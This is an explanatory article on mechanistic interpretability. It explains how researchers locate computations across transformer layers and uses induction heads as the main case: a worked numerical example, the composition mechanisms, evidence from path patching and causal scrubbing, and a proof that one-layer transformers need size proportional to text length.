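# Cross-layer circuits in transformers: induction heads and the problem of locating computation

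## What is a layer, and what does it mean to say where a computation happens?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It is a stack of similar blocks, or layers, which process a text one after another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how such a network arrives at its output, and try to work out which of its internal parts carry out a given computation. They often report their findings by layer, attributing one computation to layer 12 and another to the middle layers. Some of the mechanisms they understand best do not fit this format, because they consist of components in different layers that only work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text and depends on another component in an earlier layer.

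### One token's way through the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This section follows the last token, "of", in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" through a decoder-only transformer. This kind of model predicts the next token, and each position in the text has access only to itself and earlier positions.

The model first looks up "of" in its embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total. Each later component computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that is the source of much of this vocabulary,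 describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector.

Each layer writes twice. Its attention heads go first. An attention head copies information from some positions to others. For the position of "of", a head computes a score for every position up to and including its own, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If it puts most of its weight on "Colosseum" (it "attends" to that word), the vector it writes at "of" will mostly carry information from the position of "Colosseum". Two matrices are enough to describe this:

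$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream at the position that receives the information, $x_j$ is the stream at a position that may supply it, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight computed from the scores. The matrix $W_{QK}$, called the head's QK circuit, combines the query and key weights and determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV}$, called the OV circuit, combines the value and output weights and determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

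The two circuits work separately, which sometimes causes a model to make mistakes. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK circuit causes both "in" and "at" to attend to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into support for both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending to "keep", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in small models.

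The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads and transforms each position's vector without moving information between positions. It projects the vector into a wider space, typically four times as wide as the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the wider vector, and projects the result back down. The entries of the wider vector are the MLP's neurons. In the example, an MLP at the position of "Colosseum" might add the information that the building is in Rome, and a head in a later layer might copy that information to the position of "of".

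After the last layer has written its output, the model multiplies the stream at "of" by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Rome" gets the highest probability. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with a separate term for each component's output, as the teaching notes *Formulation* show (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024). One term comes from the embedding alone, without passing through any layer, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

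### The stream as a sum

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the residual stream after layer $L$ in this way (with the notation slightly simplified):

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Later layers add terms to the sum without replacing earlier ones, so layer 2's outputs are still terms in the sum at layer 30.

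A component can therefore use the output of any earlier component directly, however many layers separate them. For example, suppose the stream has only three entries and an MLP in layer 2 writes (0, 3, 0). If layers 3 to 8 write only to the first and last entries, a head in layer 9 whose input weights pick out the middle entry receives the 3 unchanged, just as it would have in layer 3. Elhage and colleagues express this connection as a matrix product, $W_I^{(9)} W_O^{(2)}$, where $W_O^{(2)}$ is the earlier component's output weights and $W_I^{(9)}$ is the later component's input weights. They call such products virtual weights. The product describes how strongly the later component picks up what the earlier one wrote, though no such matrix exists in the model's code. For many pairs of heads the connection is close to zero, because each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often of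 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads' subspaces can easily fail to overlap.

Real models are more complicated than the toy example. A later component can cancel an earlier output by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Many signals also have to share the same space in the stream, which researchers call superposition. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models also normalise the stream each time a component reads from it. Most of that step can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor remains that varies with the input, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that run through different layers.

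### Why dependence requires depth

All the heads in a layer receive the same input, the stream as the previous layer left it. They run in parallel, so none of them can use what another head in the same layer produces. A head that depends on another head's result has to be in a later layer. Textbook descriptions can obscure this independence because they stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix, which looks like a step that mixes the heads. But the matrix can be split into one block per head, which shows that the operation is a sum of separate contributions.

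Unlike a head, an MLP reads the stream after the heads in its own layer have written to it, so a single layer can copy information and then transform it. The Colosseum example takes at least two layers because the transformation comes first. The MLP adds "Rome" at the position of "Colosseum", and a head in a later layer then carries it to "of".

So a layer's number mainly indicates its place in the order of computation. It determines which outputs a component can receive and which components can receive its output. Components in the same layer need not work together. Two heads in layer 5 may be unrelated, while one of them forms a circuit with a head in layer 20.

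Researchers call such a working unit a circuit. They treat the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry information between them. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of this graph whose components and connections jointly contribute to a particular computation. In the example, the circuit would include the MLP at "Colosseum", the head that copies its output, and the connection between the two. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole task, represented by a set of prompts, while others look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. Either way, the circuit usually explains only part of the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues estimate that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance.

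### Three meanings of "the computation is in layer L"

Suppose someone claims that a model computes the Colosseum's location in layer 10. They could mean that the city can be decoded from the residual stream at layer 10, that intervening at layer 10 changes the answer, or that the weights that turn "Colosseum" into "Rome" are in layer 10. Researchers test these claims with different tools.

Researchers test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. For example, they might collect the layer-10 vectors for a thousand landmarks and train a linear probe, $\hat{y} = g(W x_{10} + b)$, to name each landmark's city. If the probe succeeds on landmarks outside its training set, the information is present at layer 10. The classifier should be simple, because a powerful one may compute the answer itself or exploit noise. Researchers often check for this by training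 the same probe on random labels. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its success is weak evidence about the model.

Even a good probe result does not show that the model uses the information. Outputs persist in the stream, so information that layer 4 wrote may remain decodable at layers 5 to 30 even if no later component reads it. To test for use, researchers can remove the information by subtracting the vector's component along the probe's direction, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information mattered, provided the removal damaged nothing else. The test is inconclusive if behaviour stays the same, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

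This removal is called ablation, and it is the simplest kind of intervention. Researchers set a component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many prompts, and run the rest of the model as usual. Suppose the probability of "Rome" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when they ablate one head in layer 12. Then the head was necessary, or nearly so, for this answer. But ablation does not show what the head contributed, which may have been the name of the city or just the information that a city name should come next.

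Activation patching narrows this down. Researchers run the model on a second prompt, say "The Louvre is in the city of", and save an internal value. They then run the original prompt and put the saved value in the place of the original one. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". If $M$ is 4 in the normal run and −3 in the patched run, the effect is 7, and the model now answers "Paris". Both prompts ask for a city, so the patched value must carry something that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre.

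The interpretation of a patching result depends on what researchers patch. If they replace the whole stream at one position after layer 10, they replace everything that the embedding and the first ten layers have put there. A large effect then means that the relevant information was at that position and that later layers used it, but not that layer 10 produced it. Patching the embedding of "Colosseum" would change the answer too, because it amounts to changing the word, but that would not show that the embedding table computes the city. Patching the output of a single head or MLP is a narrower test.

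Path patching is even narrower because it changes only one connection. Suppose a head in layer 7 and an MLP in layer 9 both read what an MLP in layer 3 wrote. Ordinary patching of the layer-3 output changes the input of both. In path patching, researchers subtract the original layer-3 output from the layer-7 head's input and add the layer-3 output from the other prompt. Every other component keeps its original input, apart from changes that the layer-7 head passes on. Any change in the answer must then have come through this one connection. The method works because the stream is a sum, so researchers can replace a single term. It is slow because a large model has so many connections to test.

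None of these interventions shows which weights perform the computation. Ablating the head that copies "Rome" from the position of "Colosseum" to the position of "of" makes the answer fail, and patching its output with the value from the Louvre prompt changes the answer to "Paris". But the head's weights need not contain anything about Rome, since it would copy "Paris" just as well. The weights that connect the building to its city are in the earlier MLP.

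In small models, researchers can sometimes read a component's function from its weights. Elhage and colleagues examined the OV circuits of a one-layer model without MLPs and tested mathematically whether attending to a token made the model more likely to predict that token next. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. They considered the test good evidence but not proof, because a head can pass it and still lower the probability of some of the tokens it attends to.

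For larger models, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experimental test that uses two versions of a model, one before and one after training to follow instructions. The test copies the weights of a single component from the trained version into the original, keeps the input fixed, and measures how far this restores an internal direction associated with following the instruction. It finds weights that the additional training changed, but it cannot find weights that are important in both versions.

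### Where the meanings come apart

Several recent experiments suggest that the three meanings do not always refer to the same layer, so the distinction between them matters in practice.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, compared decodability with causal effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They generated 28 dialogues in which two characters plan a research project. The characters range from a high-school student to a professor but never state their credentials, so the model has to infer its partner's expertise. Probes for the partner's level were most accurate at layer 8 (0.79, against a chance level of 0.25) and had dropped to near chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their internal vectors to the stream at a chosen layer. On a scale where 1 means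 the full difference reaches the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

Some rise with depth is inevitable because a change at the last layer has to score about 1, but random vectors of the same size produced no comparable rise. A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured the effect with another probe at the last layer, even though probes for this attribute were doing poorly by layer 40. Their check without a probe is therefore stronger evidence. Changes in the later layers replaced about one in three of the model's five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. The changes at layer 8 may have had little effect because the rest of the dialogue still held information about the original partner, which heads in later layers could copy again. The study covers one model and a small set of dialogues that the same model wrote,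 so the exact layer numbers may not apply to other models.

The mismatch also appears in image models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects changed the answer, although probes found little there. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

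Sometimes a probe is accurate at the same layer where interventions have the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. At layer 5, a probe along one direction in the residual stream reached perfect accuracy, and interventions along that direction had their largest effect. However, the probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so someone who had only the probe would not have known to pick layer 5.

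Analyzing a model's weights can locate a computation in yet another place. Sun and colleagues applied both activation patching and weight patching to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had to follow an instruction about writing in capital letters. Activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly MLP neurons in the early layers, with little overlap. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, as one would expect of components that pass on a signal from elsewhere. The researchers then traced which neurons supplied the heads and found many that weight patching had identified. The two methods had apparently found different parts of one circuit, several layers apart.

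It is therefore not obvious what "the computation is in layer L" means for a mechanism that spans several layers. Induction heads are a good test case because researchers can follow them step by step and check whether decodability, the effects of intervention and the weights that perform the computation all indicate the same location.

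## How do two attention heads in different layers form an induction head?

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. This helps even with names and phrases that the model never saw in training, because the head only needs the earlier text. Elhage and colleagues identified and named these heads in 2021. In their example from the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, an induction head helps the model complete multi-token names such as "Dursley".

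To predict B, a head at the second A has to attend to B and copy it. But before any layer has run, the stream at B contains nothing about the token before it. B and the second A therefore share no information at this stage, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The head could easily attend to the first A, but copying from there would only predict another A.

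A head in an earlier layer solves this by marking B with the token that came before it. The whole mechanism takes three steps:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there. At B, it writes that the previous token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A compares its own token with these marks and attends to the position whose previous token was A.
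3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which is B, and so raises B's logit.

The first step takes place at B's position, before the second A appears. The previous-token head writes information about the preceding token at every position, whether or not the text repeats.

### A worked example

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for setting a transformer's weights by hand so that it performs induction. The following example uses a small model of the same kind, with a four-token vocabulary, and the prompt D A B C A.

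Each token is a one-hot vector, a list of four entries with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 elsewhere. The residual stream has three blocks of four entries. The first block holds the current token. The second and third blocks start empty and have room for the previous token and the prediction, respectively. The unembedding matrix reads only the third block.

The first-layer head copies the token at each position into the previous-token block of the next position. The second-layer head then compares the current-token block at the last position with the previous-token block at every position. A match scores 5 and a mismatch scores 0.

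| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | D | A | B | C | A |
| Previous-token block after layer 1 | empty | D | A | B | C |
| Score from position 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from position 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Attention without the first head | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

To turn scores into attention weights, the head exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The weight on B is

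$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4e^0} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} \approx 0.97$$

The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the current-token blocks and writes the result to the prediction block. B gets 0.97, A gets about 0.01 in total from its two positions, and C and D get less than 0.01 each.

If the first head is removed, the previous-token blocks stay empty, so no position matches and all five scores are 0. The second head then attends equally to all five positions. A occurs twice, so it gets 0.4 while B gets 0.2, and the model now predicts A.

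Yet the first head added nothing directly to any token's logit, because it writes only to the previous-token block, which the unembedding matrix does not read. At the last position it wrote C, which the second head did not use. Its useful output was the A it wrote at B's position, which affected the prediction only by changing where the second head attended.

The circuit needs an addition if A has already occurred more than once before the current A. In D A B A C A, both B and C follow an A, and each gets about 0.49 of the attention. Yang and colleagues add a small bias toward later positions, so that the model predicts C, the most recent continuation.

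### The mechanism in matrices

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. The head computes the query by multiplying the residual stream at the receiving position by its query weights, and the key by multiplying the stream at a possible source position by its key weights. Since both come from the stream, either can include what an earlier head wrote.

Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. After a previous-token head in layer 1, and leaving out all other heads, the stream at position $j$ is

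$$x_j = e_j + W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_{j-1}$$

In the example, the matrix $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ moves the previous token into a block of its own. A trained model has no such neat blocks, but the matrix still turns the token's vector into a different one, which *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes as a remapping. Later heads can therefore distinguish "A is here" from "A was the previous token".

Putting this stream into the second head's score gives four terms:

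$$
\begin{aligned}
x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, x_j \;=\;& e_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, e_j \\
&+\; e_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_{j-1} \\
&+\; (W_{OV}^{(1)} e_{i-1})^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, e_j \\
&+\; (W_{OV}^{(1)} e_{i-1})^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_{j-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The term in the first line compares the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and does not involve the earlier head. The term in the second line compares the token at $i$ with the token before $j$, which produces induction. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In the third line, the earlier head's output enters the query instead, which is Q-composition, and in the last line it enters both.

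Elhage and colleagues write the induction term in a compact form:

$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E$$

The first factor describes how information moved between positions on its way to the query. It is the identity because the information did not move. The second factor describes how information moved between positions on its way to the key. It is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moved the information from the previous position. The matrix $W$, which contains the embedding matrix $W_E$, describes how the query and key sides combine into a score.

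$W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row A and column C is the score that a query token A gives to a position whose previous token was C. For induction, the diagonal entries have to be large, because there A and C are the same token. In the worked example, $W$ is five times the identity matrix.

Researchers can split trained models' scores in the same way if they first deal with the normalisation step. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, after converting them into versions without normalisation.

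### V-composition and virtual attention heads

An earlier head's output can also enter the later head's values, the vectors that the later head copies. This is called V-composition. In the example, it would occur if the second head copied the previous-token block instead of the current-token block. The second head would still attend to B, but it would copy the A that the first head had put there, so information would travel from the first A to B and then to the last A.

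Two moves like this amount to one longer move, so Elhage and colleagues treat the pair as one virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern, $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, and its own OV circuit, $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. For example, two previous-token heads in a row act as one head that attends two tokens back. The researchers often found previous-token heads but no heads that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already provide that function. An induction head and its previous-token head do not merge in this way, because the earlier head changes the later head's attention pattern, and no single head with fixed weights would produce the same pattern.

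Potential virtual heads far outnumber real ones. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in the small model they studied, but they speculate that virtual heads are important in large models.

### A second algorithm that uses positions

Induction heads can also form through Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two versions. In the Q-composition version, the first-layer head attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token and copies their position instead of their identity.

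In the prompt D A B C A, this head attends from the last A to the first A and writes "position 2" at the last A. The induction head shifts this position forward by one in its query, so it attends to position 3, where B is. The shift is easy to implement if the model represents positions by sines and cosines. If position $p$ is the point $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$ on a circle, a matrix that rotates by the angle $\omega$ moves the point for position 2 to the point for position 3.

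*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2. The mechanism works only if positions are part of the residual stream, because the first head has to copy them. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, positions affect only queries and keys, which rules the mechanism out. Rotary position encoding, a popular method, also keeps positions out of the stream. The walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* adds that a model might reconstruct positions in some other way, but its author knew of no case where this leads to induction by Q-composition.

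Both versions produce the same attention from the last A to B, so the version a model uses cannot be identified from the induction head's attention pattern alone. They differ in where the earlier head writes the information that the induction head uses. In K-composition it writes to B, before the repetition begins, while in Q-composition it writes to the last A, which it can do only once that token has arrived.

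### Where is the computation in the worked example?

Where the computation appears to happen depends on whether we use decodability, intervention or weights to locate it. A probe trained to identify the correct next token from the residual stream at the last position can succeed only after layer 2, because until then the stream there contains A and C but not B. But a probe at B's position could already read the pair "A, then B", on which the prediction depends, after layer 1.

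Ablating either head ruins the prediction, which implicates both layers. Patching only the first head's output can change which token the model predicts. On the prompt D B A C A, that head writes B at position 3 and A at position 4. If researchers put these values into the run on D A B C A, the last A matches position 4, and the model gives C a probability of 0.97. The patched values change the prediction even though they encode only which token precedes each position.

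The rule that connects A to "the token after A" is the matrix $W$, a product of weights from both layers, so the computation isn't located in one layer's weights either. The first head's weights shift every token by one position, whether or not it repeats. The second head's weights compare the current token with a block that would be empty without the first head.

A method that scores one head at a time can easily miss the previous-token head in the earlier layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head's processing in a trained model departs from the processing expected if attention depended only on token types and how often they occur together. Three induction heads ranked in the top twenty by this measure, while the three previous-token heads that supply them ranked near the bottom. The low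 ranking accurately describes the previous-token heads, which attend to the previous token in almost any text, but it would be a poor guide to which heads the model needs for induction.

Elhage and colleagues point out a similar weakness in gradient-based methods, which estimate a component's importance from the effect of a very small change. In the worked example, raising the match score slightly above 5 increases B's share by only about 0.026 per unit, because the head's attention is already close to its maximum. Removing the match reduces B's share by 0.77. The closer an induction head's attention is to its maximum, the less importance such a method assigns to the token before B.

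Training also shows how closely the two heads depend on each other. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial task that requires finding a match and copying what follows it. At step 120, no head attended to the previous token or acted as an induction head. By step 200, the first-layer heads attended to the previous token and the second-layer heads acted as induction heads, and the model's error had dropped at the same time.

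### The evidence from two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs, and supported it with several kinds of evidence. They first looked for pairs of heads that might work together, by calculating a composition score for each pair. For K-composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

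where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head's keys read from the part of the stream to which the earlier head writes. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ takes its place, and for V-composition, $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ does. The two heads in the worked example score 0.5 for K-composition and 0 for the other two. Since even random matrices score above zero, the researchers subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes.

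In the original diagram, the only substantial composition was K-composition, which connected several second-layer heads to a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. Most heads appeared not to compose with any other head.

The diagram was wrong, as the researchers explained in a later correction. To speed up the calculation, their software had changed the order in which it multiplied the matrices. This doesn't affect some quantities, such as eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. The software had in effect measured whether the induction head's query used the same part of the stream that the earlier head wrote to. That quantity responds strongly to induction and hides other kinds of composition, so the original diagram made the previous-token head look like the only significant source. In the corrected diagram, the connection to that head is as important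 as before, which preserves the central finding, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

A high composition score shows that two heads interact. To test whether they also match identical tokens, the researchers calculated the eigenvalues of $W$. An eigenvector of $W$ is a combination of tokens that $W$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalues are positive, a token's attention scores tend to be high for positions that follow the same or related tokens. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. The eigenvalues of their OV circuits were too, which indicates that the heads copy tokens.

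Elhage and colleagues argued that this reasoning was not circular, even though they had picked out the heads by their K-composition, because strong composition could also have produced negative eigenvalues. As with the copying test on the one-layer model, though, the result is good evidence but not proof.

The researchers also tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Such text has no grammar or familiar phrases, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, but a head that worked by a different mechanism could pass the same test.

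Finally, the team checked whether virtual attention heads might be important in total even though each one seemed negligible. No component's output corresponds to a virtual head, so they could not simply switch these heads off. Instead they ran the model several times:

- In the first run, they recorded every head's attention pattern. All later runs used these recorded patterns.
- In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream in its place. The prediction then depended on the embedding alone, and the saved outputs were those that the heads produce without input from other heads.
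- In the third run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. The improvement over the second run measures what the heads contribute individually.
- Each further run allowed chains with one more head, so the next improvement measures the effect of virtual heads made from two heads.

The virtual heads had only a small effect in this model, and the individual heads that contributed most were in the second layer. However, the recorded attention patterns already include the results of Q- and K-composition. The induction heads' measured contribution therefore includes the whole benefit of attending to the right place, although they could not have attended there without the previous-token head.

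### How complete is the simple account?

These results support each part of the mechanism, but they do not show how much of an induction head's behaviour the mechanism explains. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues tested this on a similar two-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained on web text. They used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head and two induction heads.

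The simple account implies that an induction head's value depends only on the token at B, its query only on the token at the second A, and its key only on the output of the previous-token head. The researchers left these paths intact and fed data from unrelated text into every other path leading to the two induction heads. They then measured how much the model's loss changed at each token. On their scale, 100% means the loss stays the same at every token, and 0% means the hypothesis does no better than claiming the induction heads are irrelevant.

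The simple account scored 28.2%. When the researchers tested its parts separately, the claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about keys 53.3%, and the claim about queries 48.7%. They then added paths step by step to see what was missing.

Several first-layer heads attend largely to their own position, which adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads use this copy as well as the original embedding, and including the copy raised the score to 48.6%. The induction heads also match more than one token, so they respond more strongly if the last few tokens before B recur together. Allowing for a window of three tokens raised the score to 55.2%.

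One of the two heads also makes some words more likely simply because they have already appeared, whatever came before them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this "parroting". When they included the paths for it, the score reached 73.5%, which left more than a quarter of the effect unexplained.

Path patching of this kind is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, which replaces everything that is irrelevant under a hypothesis with values from other inputs. Causal scrubbing of a two-layer model of the same design gives higher figures but a similar pattern. The simple account recovers 35% of the difference in loss between the intact model and one whose induction heads receive unrelated text. Including the heads that attend to their own position raises this to 62%, and a window of three tokens raises it to 76%. The most refined version, which also allows for exceptions in the previous-token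 head, recovers 89%. For example, that head often skips back two tokens when the previous word is "a".

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The scrubbing test covers only tokens after which induction tends to help. It also compares average losses, so an error that raises the loss at one token can cancel an error that lowers it at another. The path-patching test counts every deviation from the full model at every token. Suppose a text contains "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk". A patched model that is worse at induction does better here, but the test still counts the difference against the hypothesis.

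On either measure, the two-head circuit is part of what induction heads do, but most of their effect in these models also depends on other inputs. Nearly all of these come from the first layer, so with the corrections, the mechanism depends more on earlier heads.

### Induction in larger models

Researchers have found the same kind of connection in models with more layers. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a pair of heads in GPT-2. Head 11 of layer 4 attends to the previous token and influences the keys of head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero).

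In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) looked for induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They used auxiliary networks to break the residual stream into features, which are properties of the text such as "this is a first name". Because an attention score is a product of query and key, they could split each score into contributions from pairs of features.

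One of their prompts mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the first step of the mechanism, a group of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated features for "the last token was Aunt". In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" and copied the name. The keys at "Sally" included a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This directly tests K-composition in a large model, but only on one prompt.

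The circuit was much messier than in the two-layer models. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, partly because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to the name. The heads that acted as previous-token heads also responded to content. Their scores came mainly from a first name in the query and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the role of position.

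The model also used more than one kind of match at a time. In a second prompt, about an Aunt Mary Sue, the text ends with "Aunt Mary" and the model predicts "Sue". Part of the score came from matching "Mary" with a feature for "the token after Mary", as in the simple circuit. Another part came from matching names of aunts and uncles with each other. This match is less specific, since it would also favour the name of a different aunt.

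## Why does the circuit need two layers, and does it matter which two?

Both versions of the induction circuit use two heads in different layers, but this alone does not prove that induction needs two layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can perform induction only if it is very large.

### The bound for one layer

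In their version of the task, the model has to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. If there is no earlier copy, it outputs a special symbol. They measure a transformer's size as the product of its number of heads $h$, its embedding dimension $m$ (the width of its vectors) and the number of bits $p$ with which it stores each number. A one-layer transformer that solves the task for texts of $n$ tokens must satisfy

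$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. This holds even if the vocabulary has only three tokens. A two-layer transformer needs just one head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension, and its precision has to grow only in proportion to $\log n$ (if the vocabulary is no larger than $n$). Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the minimum size for one layer, while two layers need only a constant number of extra bits per stored number.

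The theorem covers a broad class of one-layer models. The queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and the model can apply any function to the attention output, so the bound holds even with an MLP of unlimited size after the heads.

### The communication argument

The proof uses a problem in which Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice can send him one message, but she doesn't know which bit he wants, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. If her message were shorter, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer for one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

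Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction problem with the tokens 0, 1 and ?. They place a marker $e_i$ before each of Alice's bits and a question mark at the end:

$$e_1\; f_1\; e_2\; f_2\; \ldots\; e_k\; f_k\; ?$$

The marker before each bit is ? if Bob wants that bit and 0 otherwise. If Alice's string is 1011 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?. The earlier question mark is at position 3, and the token after it is 0, Alice's second bit. A model that performs induction on the final question mark therefore outputs the bit Bob wants.

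Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the task. Alice and Bob can run it together, although each of them knows only half of the text. At the last position, a head's output is a weighted average of the values at all positions, which splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$Y = \frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores at Alice's positions, and $N_A$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the value vector at that position. $Z_B$ and $N_B$ are the corresponding sums over Bob's markers and the final question mark.

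Alice can compute her part alone, because the query comes from the final question mark, which both of them know, and the keys and values at her positions depend only on her own bits and their positions. She sends Bob the average $N_A / Z_A$, which is $m$ numbers, and $\log Z_A$, which is one more. Bob combines these with his own part to get the head's output. If Alice rounds each number to within $2^{-3p}$, the error in the output stays below $2^{-p}$, so a few times $p$ bits per number are enough.

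For all $h$ heads together, the message contains at most $C\,h\,m\,p$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. It must also contain at least $k$ bits, and the text has $n = 2k + 1$ tokens, so

$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C} \;=\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

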